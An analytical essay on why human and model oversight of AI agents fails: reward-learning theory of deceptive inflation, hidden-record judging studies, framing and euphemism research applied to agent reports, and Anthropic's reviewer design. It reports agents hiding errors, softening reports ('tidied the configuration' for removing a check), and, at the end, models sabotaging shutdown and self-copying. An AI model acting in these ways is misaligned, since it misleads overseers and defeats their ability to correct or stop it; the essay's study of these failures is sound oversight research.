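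The evaluator then compares pairs of observations and usually prefers the one with the higher rating. The probability of preferring it is σ(β × the difference in ratings), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero, and β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the higher-rated one. If each course of events always produces the same observation, training on enough of these comparisons favors the behavior that looks best on average. Lang and colleagues call this average appearance J_obs, and the true average value J.

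Behavior can look better than it is, which they call overestimation, or worse than it is, which they call underestimation. For any way of behaving,

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Their main theorem follows from this. Suppose training produces behavior that looks better than the best behavior but is actually worse. The difference between appearance and reality must then be larger for the trained behavior than for the best behavior. Evaluators must therefore overestimate the trained behavior more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, or both. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

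Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from a version of this result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, in which a worse agent can look best only if evaluation errors favor it by at least as much as it falls short. They then train agents against a monitor that sees the entire run and earns rewards for exposing deception.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can discard its error messages. The evaluator sees a log with no errors whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate this log highly, so the agent will learn to hide its errors.

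Their example of overjustification is another installation, where the normal log is empty if all goes well. An evaluator who suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the job will rate it poorly. The agent then learns to print a long log to prove it did the work, even though the evaluator would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

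More suspicion is therefore only a partial solution. Evaluators who trust silence too much encourage agents to hide things, but if they become too suspicious of it, they encourage agents to spend effort on looking good.

But some overjustification may be worth having. Suppose an agent that deletes only local branches attaches a full listing to prove it, and reading the listing lowers the result's value to the reviewer from 10 points to 9. By the definition, this is overjustification. But the reviewer doesn't know beforehand that the agent would have left the server alone, so a certain 9 is better than a gamble with an average of 7.48. A one-line label they could trust would give them the same assurance with less reading.

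### Recovering what people actually want

The simplest way to get accurate ratings is for the evaluator to know how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action, and reasons correctly, then J_obs equals J, even if the evaluator observes nothing. An overseer who knew that the agent always chose the worst deletion would rate "delete the stale branches" at −100. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and an overseer who knew an agent that well would have little need to watch it.

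A second approach accepts that evaluators have mistaken or incomplete beliefs, and has the designers correct for them during training. Suppose the designers know the overseer's probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, but not how much the overseer values each outcome. Write x, y and z for the values of local deletion, merged remote deletion and unmerged remote deletion. The rating of 7.48 tells the designers that

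0.9x + 0.08y + 0.02z = 7.48

The true values of 10, 6 and −100 fit this equation, but so do 7.56, 6 and 10 (allowing for rounding). Someone with the second set of values would be pleased when unmerged work disappears, and an agent trained on them would delete such work whenever it could. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined.

Ratings of other descriptions can remove it. The overseer rated "on this computer" at 10, so x is 10, and rated "on the shared server" at −15.2, so 0.8y + 0.2z = −15.2. If the overseer also rates "delete merged branches on the shared server" at 6, then y is 6 and z is −100, so the designers can work out how bad the disaster is even though the overseer never rated it on its own.

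The general condition for recovering the evaluator's true ranking is ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}. Here B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs, and ker B contains every change to the values of events that would leave all the evaluator's ratings the same. Im Γ contains every set of values that could come from adding up rewards for individual moments. If the two sets share only the zero element, meaning no change at all, the designers can work out every value from enough comparisons, up to a constant added to all of them that doesn't affect the ranking.

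Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. They tested the approach on four toy problems with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training got all four wrong, while correcting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best action in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

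In some situations, ordinary training fails no matter how the evaluator rates the actions. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions, in which the best action usually looks identical to a worse one but occasionally produces the same result as the third. If the evaluator prefers the shared appearance, training selects the worse lookalike, because it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator prefers the third action's appearance, training selects the third action. Either way, training never selects the best action, and more careful rating can't make up for a distinction the evaluator can't see.

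No real evaluator has a probability for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that people notice features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like or dislike it. The designers can recover the true values if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that evaluators believe they see can produce every combination that can actually occur.

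In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The ratings then contain no information about how the evaluator feels about security holes, so an agent that learned to like them would be consistent with all the feedback. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a hole that the evaluator does notice, makes it possible to infer the evaluator's attitude correctly. The evaluator still misses the first hole, but this no longer matters as long as the designers know about the mistake.

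In the robot hand case, designers who knew evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could treat the praise as praise for holding the ball. Unlike the white lines, which changed what evaluators saw, this method would change what the designers conclude from the same votes.

Designers rarely know evaluators' beliefs so precisely. Lang and Forré show that a broader model also works, as long as it can represent everything in the evaluator's own way of thinking and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this on people. With permission prompts, the method can improve what an agent learns from a mistaken approval, but it can't restore branches the agent has already deleted.

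### The same run, seen differently

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measures how verdicts on the same agent runs change when judges see more or less of the record. The judges were seven language models, and no people took part. The models judged 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, each a recorded agent run or a pair of runs with a known correct answer. They saw each case in full, then with part of the record hidden, and then with the hidden part restored.

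The study hid material much as real agent systems do. Some views merged several operations into one, some put work behind a handoff to another agent, and some compacted the earlier history to save space. The table counts only verdicts that were correct on the full view.

| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts that failed | Became wrong | Became no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations merged into a larger one | 31.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% |
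| Work delegated out of sight | 30.9% | 13.2% | 17.7% |
| Earlier history compacted | 20.3% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

In more than half the failures in the first two rows, the judge gave no usable verdict. That is inconvenient, but "I can't tell" may be the right answer when evidence is missing. How often judges gave no verdict also depended on their instructions. When operations were merged, judges told just to give a verdict got 15.8% of these cases wrong and gave no verdict in 0.7%. Judges told to check first whether they had enough evidence got 10.6% wrong and gave no verdict in 24.0%.

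The wrong verdicts leaned heavily toward approval. On the two benchmarks where a verdict meant accepting or rejecting a run, judges told simply to give a verdict accepted 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected on the full view, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had correctly accepted. One possible explanation, from the model of grouped actions, is that when a single step makes a run bad and that step is out of sight, the rest of the run looks like many good ones.

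Restoring the hidden material corrected 85.5% of the failures, but introduced errors in 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct without it. Some of the failures would have been corrected anyway. In a smaller test with two of the models and two of the benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked again with the same material still hidden, which corrected between 23% and 33% of failures. Restoring the names and order of the operations but not their contents, so that a judge could see that the agent ran a delete command but not what it deleted, corrected between 34% and 54%. Restoring everything corrected between 74% and 83%.

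Hiding about three quarters of the eligible material instead of one quarter raised the failure rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points, for example from 24.3% to 31.4%. Most of the failures appeared with only a quarter hidden. This fits the idea that which facts are missing matters more than how much is missing, although some of the verdicts counted as failures might have changed on a second look at the same evidence.

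The study is less informative about levels of description, because it mostly replaced the hidden material with a marker showing that something had been there. A real summary, such as "deleted 14 branches from the shared server", is also shorter than the full record, but it can make the important fact easier to see. The results therefore show the harm of leaving things out, which a good higher-level description might avoid.

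Like language models, people can't see a hidden step, so they should also make mistakes when the deciding evidence is missing. The study gives no reason to expect the same percentages, or the same balance between wrong answers and refusals to answer. The benefit of restoring the record is especially uncertain for people, because a person may skim a long log and miss the line that matters, while a language model receives every restored line as input. In the branch example, q would then be low, and the reviewer would approve the deletion even with the evidence on the screen.

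## How wording and the author of a description change the verdict

When reviewers change their verdict after learning about a hidden step, the new verdict may be better. But people also change their verdicts when someone rewords a description without adding any facts. If they do this when overseeing AI, whoever writes the description has some control over the verdict, and in agent systems the writer is usually the agent.

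### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration, the disease problem, in 1981. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and chose between a program with a certain result and a gamble. Half read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of people saved, and half in terms of deaths.

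| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Chose the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programs. As McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) point out in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, anyone who favors the certain program in one row should favor it in the other, unless the rows differ in some other way.

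An overseer of AI could face a similar choice. Suppose a failed update has damaged 600 customer records, and an agent offers two repairs. One is certain to recover 200 records, while the other has a one-third chance of recovering all 600 and otherwise recovers none. Based on the experiment, most overseers would choose the first repair if the agent writes that it "recovers 200 records", but would gamble on the second if the agent writes that the first "loses 400 records". Either choice could be reasonable, since both repairs recover 200 records on average, but the overseer's willingness to gamble should not depend on whether the agent describes the same outcome as a recovery or a loss.

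This finding replicates well, unlike many in psychology. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, or a gap of roughly 29 percentage points. The original effect was 1.13 standard deviations, or roughly 50 points. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists four successful replications and no failures, including one that used both real and invented diseases.

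David Mandel suggested that the participants were being sensible, because they might have read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200 and "400 people will die" as at least 400, which really would make the first program sound better. In his own experiment, 58% chose the certain program under the first wording and 26% under the second. When he added the word "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, though the smaller gap could easily have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group, compared with about 38 in Mandel's, and still found a strong effect. A colleague of theirs who uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom version got 63% and 25% from 250 students.

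Moral verdicts in general seem to shift less. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral scenarios by either their good or their bad outcomes. In experiments where each person saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. If people would otherwise split evenly between two answers, 0.22 is a gap of about 11 percentage points between the wordings. That would seldom change the verdict on a single action, but over thousands of training ratings it could consistently favor one way of writing.

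Klein and colleagues also repeated a 1941 experiment with wording closer to that of a permission prompt. In the original, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. The effect in the replication was 1.96 standard deviations, three times as large as in the original. If programmers respond in the same way, "Allow this command?" will stop more commands than "Block this command?", because some people would answer no to either question. The effect may be smaller for permission prompts, since "forbid" sounds harsher in a question about political speech than "block" does in one about software.

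### Milder words

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of replacing a disagreeable term with an agreeable one, such as "torture" with "enhanced interrogation". They showed 1,906 US residents short statements about someone's actions (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*). One person might read that Emily worked at a meat processing plant, and another that she worked at a slaughterhouse.

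People judged the actions more favorably when they were described in the agreeable terms. They also rated both kinds of statement as largely truthful and considered people who used them much more moral and trustworthy than liars. A reviewer who checks only whether an agent's report is true would therefore tend to accept a euphemism.

Some of these changes in verdict may be justified responses to new information rather than framing effects. Someone who believes that a prisoner underwent "enhanced interrogation" may learn something on hearing that it was torture. In their last experiment, Walker and colleagues gave some participants factual details of the events. This reduced the influence of the terms but didn't eliminate it, so some of the original effect probably came from missing information and the rest from the words themselves.

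*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total. Euphemisms made the offenses seem less severe, which made people less inclined to punish the offenders. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants translated the euphemisms into plain language.

Suppose a safety check in a configuration file keeps an agent from finishing a job, and the agent deletes the check along with some unused settings. "Tidied the configuration" and "removed the check" are both true. Judging by these experiments, reviewers would approve the first description more often, and the gap would be widest when they see only the report. Showing them the deleted lines should narrow the gap but may not close it, even for reviewers who understand that "tidied" means "deleted" here.

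In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. A summary could truthfully call this "retried the deployment".

The effect may be stronger when a description matches what the reader already wants to believe. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, compared partisan terms such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security" with a plainer description, "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". People placed more trust in speakers who used their own side's terms than in speakers who used the plain ones. Under the by-test, the partisan terms are also higher-level descriptions, since a legislature would expand voting rights by relaxing the requirements. A programmer who finds security rules a nuisance might trust an agent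 more if it reported that it had "removed a bottleneck".

### Listing the possibilities

Overseers often have to judge how likely an action is to go wrong, and wording can change that estimate too. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If H is a hypothesis and A is its alternative, the theory gives the judged probability of H as

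P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s is support, meaning how strong the evidence for each description seems. Replacing a general description with a list of its components, called unpacking, tends to increase support because the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes them pay more attention to those they remembered.

For example, suppose an agent asks to restart a server, and the overseer gives "it will go smoothly" a support of 6 and "something will go wrong" a support of 2. The overseer then judges the probability of trouble to be 2/8, or 25%. Now suppose the agent replaces "something will go wrong" with "it will fail to start, or disconnect customers, or cause some other problem". If the overseer gives these three outcomes supports of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, totalling 4, the judged probability rises to 4/10, or 40%, even though the actual risk has not changed.

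In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found that doctors judged the same set of possibilities more likely when more of them were named. They described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which got an average of 50%. The others saw a longer list that also named three diagnoses the short list had left under "none of the above". Their estimates for those three and the remaining "none of the above" added up to 69%. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and its estimated probability was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

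Unpacking also changed what people decided to do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. One version noted that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. The other also named four more serious possibilities, such as an infection inside the skull. Of the students who read the first version, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the second.

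An agent might similarly report after a failed test, "Many causes are possible, including a network timeout." The programmer knows that other causes are possible, just as the medical students did. But the theory predicts that the programmer will be less likely to investigate than if the agent had also mentioned corrupted data and its own change from that morning.

Adding examples to a description can make people judge it less likely, if the examples are untypical. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old, hated some types of pets. With no examples named, the average answer across the questions was 56.2%. It was 57.3% when the question named a typical example first ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), but fell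 to 44.6% when the example was untypical, such as horses. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*.

People may sometimes average the support for the items on a list instead of adding it up. In the server example, suppose the agent warns that the restart "could reset the clock or cause some other problem". If a clock reset has a support of 0.5 and other problems still have 2, the average is 1.25, and the judged probability of trouble falls from 25% to about 17%. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, give another explanation based on six studies. Added detail makes an event seem less simple, which people take as a sign that it is less likely. An agent that mentions a far-fetched risk might therefore make its overseer less careful.

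### Removing a check, or failing to keep it

People judge harm more severely when somebody causes it by acting than when somebody lets it happen. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a 1991 experiment on this effect with 313 participants. In one story, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. Some participants read that John recommended the dressing, and others that he said nothing when his opponent ordered it. The opponent got a stomachache either way. In the experiment's two stories, participants rated the harmful acts as more immoral than the omissions by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and saw a stronger causal link between the acts and the harm.

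The two versions of John's story differ in what he did, so the experiment doesn't show a framing effect. But the same software change can often be described as either an act or an omission. If an agent rewrites a server's configuration file from scratch and the new file lacks the old safety check, the agent both "removed the check" and "did not carry the check over". The prediction is that overseers will object less to the second description, even though the server is equally unprotected.

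That prediction assumes that people respond to a description of an omission as they do to an actual omission. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, provide some support. They gave people moral dilemmas in which one group or another would die, and described the same outcomes in terms of either killing or saving. People were more willing to divert a runaway trolley when the question was about saving the five people on the main track than when it was about killing the one on the side track. However, those wordings also draw attention to different people, so the experiment only indirectly tests how people respond to "removed" and "did not carry over".

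### When the agent writes the description

An agent usually writes the text that a reviewer reads first, such as a label for a command, a plan, or a summary of finished work. This text may contain honest mistakes. An agent that deletes a colleague's branch because it mistakes the branch for its own will probably also report that it deleted its own branch. It would write the same sentence if it were right, so a reviewer needs other evidence to catch the mistake, such as a server record of who created the branch.

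Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model modified a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator came to believe that the model had completed a checklist. In the same year, Wen and colleagues studied real people who had limited time or ability to judge answers to questions and computer programs. According to Lang and Forré, models misled these people into overestimating the models' performance.

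This is direct evidence of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. In both studies people judged AI, unlike in the experiments on diseases and tennis players. But they judged answers and programs, and a report of actions could be easier or harder to check. Both studies also date from 2024. Today's agents make fewer mistakes on such tasks than models did then, though they may write more convincing accounts of their remaining mistakes.

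Training on human ratings can make reports more persuasive without making them false. If raters prefer "tidied the configuration" to "removed the check" and see nothing dishonest in it, the milder report earns more reward. The agent learns to write that way, even if its actions stay the same.

Anthropic tried to remove this influence when it built auto mode, in which a language model replaces the user in approving or blocking a coding agent's actions. Anthropic gives this reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent asks to run. It withholds the agent's prose, the agent's descriptions of the tool calls, and the results of those calls. Anthropic withholds the prose because the agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. Withholding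 the results protects the reviewer from hostile instructions in files and web pages.

The company also tested alternatives on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. Its reviewer performed worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the decision. The result is suggestive, but the sample was small. Because the test added both kinds of text at once, we can't tell how much of the decline came from the agent's messages. The reviewer was a language model, and people might respond differently.

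Sheshanarayana and Goli, by contrast, found that judges made more mistakes when part of a run was hidden. The two results are compatible, because their study hid evidence of what the agent had done, while Anthropic's reviewer still sees the tool calls and misses the agent's comments on them, which may be mostly persuasion.

A third version of Anthropic's reviewer was given only the tool calls. It let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests. Anthropic therefore kept the user's messages in the reviewer's input. The finished system missed 17% of the 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. One user had written "Clean up the PR", referring to a pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared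 code. The request didn't mention force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's history. A description written by a person can also be too high-level, and "clean up" can cover actions the user never considered.

The agent's wording can also be mistaken for a user's message. When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request, so whatever the second agent does to carry it out looks authorized. Anthropic's system therefore also reviews the instruction when the first agent delegates, while it is still clear that an agent wrote it.

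Leaving out the agent's prose and the results can also prevent the reviewer from knowing where the target of an action came from. In one incident, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer can't tell from the delete command alone whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against hostile text. A human reviewer might reasonably want to see the search results, which could show whether the job belonged to someone else.

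### When wording is evidence

Some psychologists argue that logically equivalent wordings don't always convey the same information, because speakers choose their words for a reason. If a careful colleague says she "tidied" a file, a listener can sensibly worry less about it, because she would probably have mentioned removing anything important.

How much an overseer can learn from the word "tidied" depends on how the writer uses it. Suppose that one edit in ten removes something important. The colleague describes 90% of her harmless edits as "tidied", but only 10% of the important ones. When she uses the word, the chance that the edit removed something important falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If an agent uses the word for 90% of both kinds, the chance stays at 10%. An overseer who reads the agent's reports as if the colleague had written them will underestimate that chance by a factor of about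 eight.

In the experiments, researchers assigned the wordings at random, so the words carried no such information. Participants may not have known this, and some of their apparent errors could come from a habit that is reasonable in other settings. Redelmeier and colleagues considered this objection to their own results, recognizing that doctors might take the mention of an outcome as a hint that it is likely. They partly answered it with another experiment, in which 52 expert physicians each judged the probability of one of four outcomes for the same heart attack patient. The physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes, but the average estimates still added up to 164%.

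An author's identity can be evidence too. Klein and colleagues found that people agreed with a quotation more, by 0.32 standard deviations, when told it came from George Washington than when told it came from Osama bin Laden. When a reader can't check a claim, its author's record is a good reason to believe or doubt it. An overseer who has found an agent's reports accurate many times has some reason to believe the next one, at least if it concerns similar work.

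The case that explanations help reviewers is strongest when an explanation contains something the reviewer can check. A reviewer has to take "this branch is safe to delete" on trust, but can check that the branch was merged on Tuesday if the agent links to the record, which the reviewer might not have found alone. Listing what could go wrong can help in the same way. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors spell out the alternatives to a favored diagnosis to avoid overconfidence in it.

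People are right to distrust an agent's wording when the agent would use the same words whether or not the action was harmful. Training that rewards approval can cause this. Suppose an agent at first says "tidied" only for harmless edits, and reviewers learn to approve those edits quickly. The agent now has a reason to use the word for important edits too, and it will keep doing so until reviewers start checking the edits themselves.

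## Reading intentions into an AI's actions

A reviewer who reads that an agent "removed the check" will often also judge whether it meant to. An intention attribution is a judgment that an agent did something on purpose. Overseers need these judgments mostly to decide what to do next. If an agent deleted customer records because it misread a request, someone can rewrite the request, but a clearer request probably won't help if the agent was covering up an earlier mistake.

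An action can be intentional under one description but not another. The agent that mistook a colleague's branch for its own deleted that branch deliberately, in whatever sense software does anything deliberately, but it doesn't follow that it deliberately deleted a colleague's work. An overseer can easily make that faulty inference after an incident, because the log shows that the agent chose the command and the incident report gives the command's worst effect.

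Side effects that an agent foresees but doesn't want are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention gives a variant of Anscombe's pump story in which a man paid to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realizes the water is poisoned. The entry counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor wants any harm. AI agents can produce written cases like this when their reasoning mentions a side effect and they go ahead anyway.

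### The chairman and the environment

Philosophers disagreed about whether foreseen side effects are intentional, so Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

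The chairman foresees the effect and is indifferent to it in both stories. Yet 82% of the first group said he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 23% of the second group said he helped it intentionally. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that nobody ever brings about a side effect intentionally, but withdrew the claim after seeing an early version of the paper.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 more people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders a squad to the top, knowing that this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. 77% of people called the effect intentional in the harmful version, and 30% did in the helpful one. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise someone gave, the more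 likely they were to call the effect intentional.

This result has held up unusually well. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project, repeated the chairman story with more than 7,000 people and found an effect of 1.75 standard deviations, larger than the original.

The cause is more disputed. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, sorts the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. Knobe's explanation is in the first group, since he thinks moral considerations help determine what people count as intentional. According to Knobe's reply to them, Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accepted that people talk this way but doubted how much the word "intentionally" reveals. Saying that the chairman "didn't intentionally harm the environment" sounds like letting him off, so people who want to blame him may avoid saying it. People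 may also be responding to a real difference between the stories, since only the chairman who does harm had a reason to stop, which he ignored.

If Adams and Steadman are right, "the agent did this on purpose" in an incident report may express the writer's disapproval, and an engineer who reads it as a finding about the agent's reasoning will be misled. If people instead call an action intentional because the agent ignored a reason not to do it, the sentence does give information about the agent, but only when the agent had some indication of the harm beforehand.

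The closest evidence about machines is the 2025 study in which people held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones when the description used mental terms. This is the chairman's asymmetry, but for responsibility rather than intention. Suppose an agent updates a shared library to fix a bug, having noted that the update will also change the speed of another team's service. Reviewers will probably call the change in speed intentional if the service slows down, but not if it speeds up. Incident logs contain only the bad side effects, so someone who knows an agent mainly through them may think it more calculating than someone who has watched all of its work would.

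### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

César Hidalgo and four colleagues compared how people in the United States reacted to the same events when a human caused them and when a machine did. Their book, *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), concludes that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". It draws on more than 80 randomized experiments.

Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the statistical model behind the slogan. Condemnation of a machine rises with the harm it did, while condemnation of a person rises with the harm multiplied by how intentional it seemed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event does 8 points of harm. A person whose apparent intention is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 gets a condemnation score of 0.8, and one whose apparent intention is 0.9 gets 7.2. A machine might get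 4 in both cases. The model explains why people judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents. In City Journal's interview *Man Judging Machine*, Hidalgo adds that people tend to treat human intention as all or nothing, so they either think someone meant to do a thing or excuse them completely.

An overseer who judged an AI agent this way would be too relaxed about near misses, such as the false police tip that ended up as spam.

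Later work suggests that the slogan may not fit current agents. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) tested whether the difference comes from how much agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel) people perceive in a machine. It found that when people credit a machine with more agency, they judge it more as they would a human, paying more attention to intention. An AI that writes out a plan and revises it when something fails is likely to seem more capable of planning than the machines in many of Hidalgo's scenarios.

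Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, review several other studies that don't fit the slogan well either. Bertram Malle and colleagues found across thirteen studies that people hold humans and robots to similar standards in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The main difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff asked people about sharing scarce resources, and found that they wanted fairness over the greatest total benefit more often from an AI than from a human. If people simply judged machines by whether they produced the best outcome, the result should have been the opposite.

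### Mentioning the programmers

People may also judge a machine differently when a description reminds them that somebody made it. Chen and Xie tested this in August 2025 with 1,002 US adults. In their scenario, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will hit a wall, killing all four. A person or robot at the scene can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Participants said whether diverting the train was morally permissible and whether the person or robot should do it.

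Each participant read one of four versions. In one, a repairman was at the switch, and in another it was an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth had the same programmed robot, but participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether the engineers should do so.

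| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The comparison between the two robot cases is the most informative, because the same robot diverts the same train in both. Mentioning the engineers lowered the share of people who found this permissible by 9 percentage points and the share who thought the robot should do it by 10. If the mention made no difference, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 3% and 1% of the time, respectively. The results for the engineers look similar but are harder to interpret, because writing a program in advance is a different act from pulling a lever.

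The permissibility result is modest for a single experiment, and the comparison with the repairman is less consistent. Participants were clearly less likely to call the diversion permissible for the programmed robot than for the repairman, but the 5-point difference in whether they said each should divert the train could easily have been chance. Also, 89 of the 1,002 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should happen anyway.

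This seems to be mostly a framing effect, because mentioning the engineers brings them to mind but tells people little that is new. Anyone who thinks about it knows that somebody programmed the robot. If the mention worked by informing people, it should have had less effect on those who already knew a lot about AI. Chen and Xie found no sign of that, whether they measured knowledge, use or training, though their test may have been too weak to detect a modest difference.

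Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two, and a language model sorted the explanations. The share of explanations based on rules or duties, such as a rule against killing, rose from 17.3% for the plain robot to 26.7% for the engineers. The objection that a robot shouldn't make such a decision at all appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the plain robot and 12.4% when the description mentioned its programmers. Chen and Xie suggest that the verdicts were stricter because a program turns one choice into a policy for every future train, and because some people object to letting machines make such choices, whatever they are programmed to do.

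Both reasons could apply to AI agents. A reviewer might accept "the agent deleted old logs to free up space" but hesitate at "the agent deleted old logs, as the company configured it to", since the second description suggests that the agent will do it again. However, the study concerned life and death in an imaginary mine, and it didn't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People may find trained behavior less deliberate, and most of a language model's behavior comes from training.

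### Slow motion

Playback speed also affects how intentional an action looks. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, showed people surveillance footage of a real murder, or replays of violent contact in professional football, either at normal speed or slowed down. Those who watched in slow motion saw the act as more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. Letting people watch at both speeds reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Spitz and colleagues (2018) found that elite soccer referees chose harsher penalties for fouls shown in slow motion.

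An agent's trace can make a short event seem long. If an agent produced forty lines of reasoning in a few seconds before deleting a file, a reviewer may spend five minutes reading them and come away feeling that the agent had plenty of time to reconsider. A log that splits the same work into forty separate commands might have the opposite effect, since people associate small units of action with mechanical behavior. More detail could therefore make an agent look either more or less deliberate, depending on whether the reviewer sees a continuous decision or a list of operations.

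### Did the models resist shutdown to save themselves?

In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could carry on, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same less often.

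A model disabled the shutdown by changing a file, which kept it running and let it finish the math. All of these can be true descriptions of what the model did in one run. People disagreed about whether it stayed on in order to finish the math or whether staying on was itself the goal.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, interpreted a related test in the second way. In that test, a chatbot that was due for replacement copied itself to another server. Hinton told an audience in July 2025 that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026).

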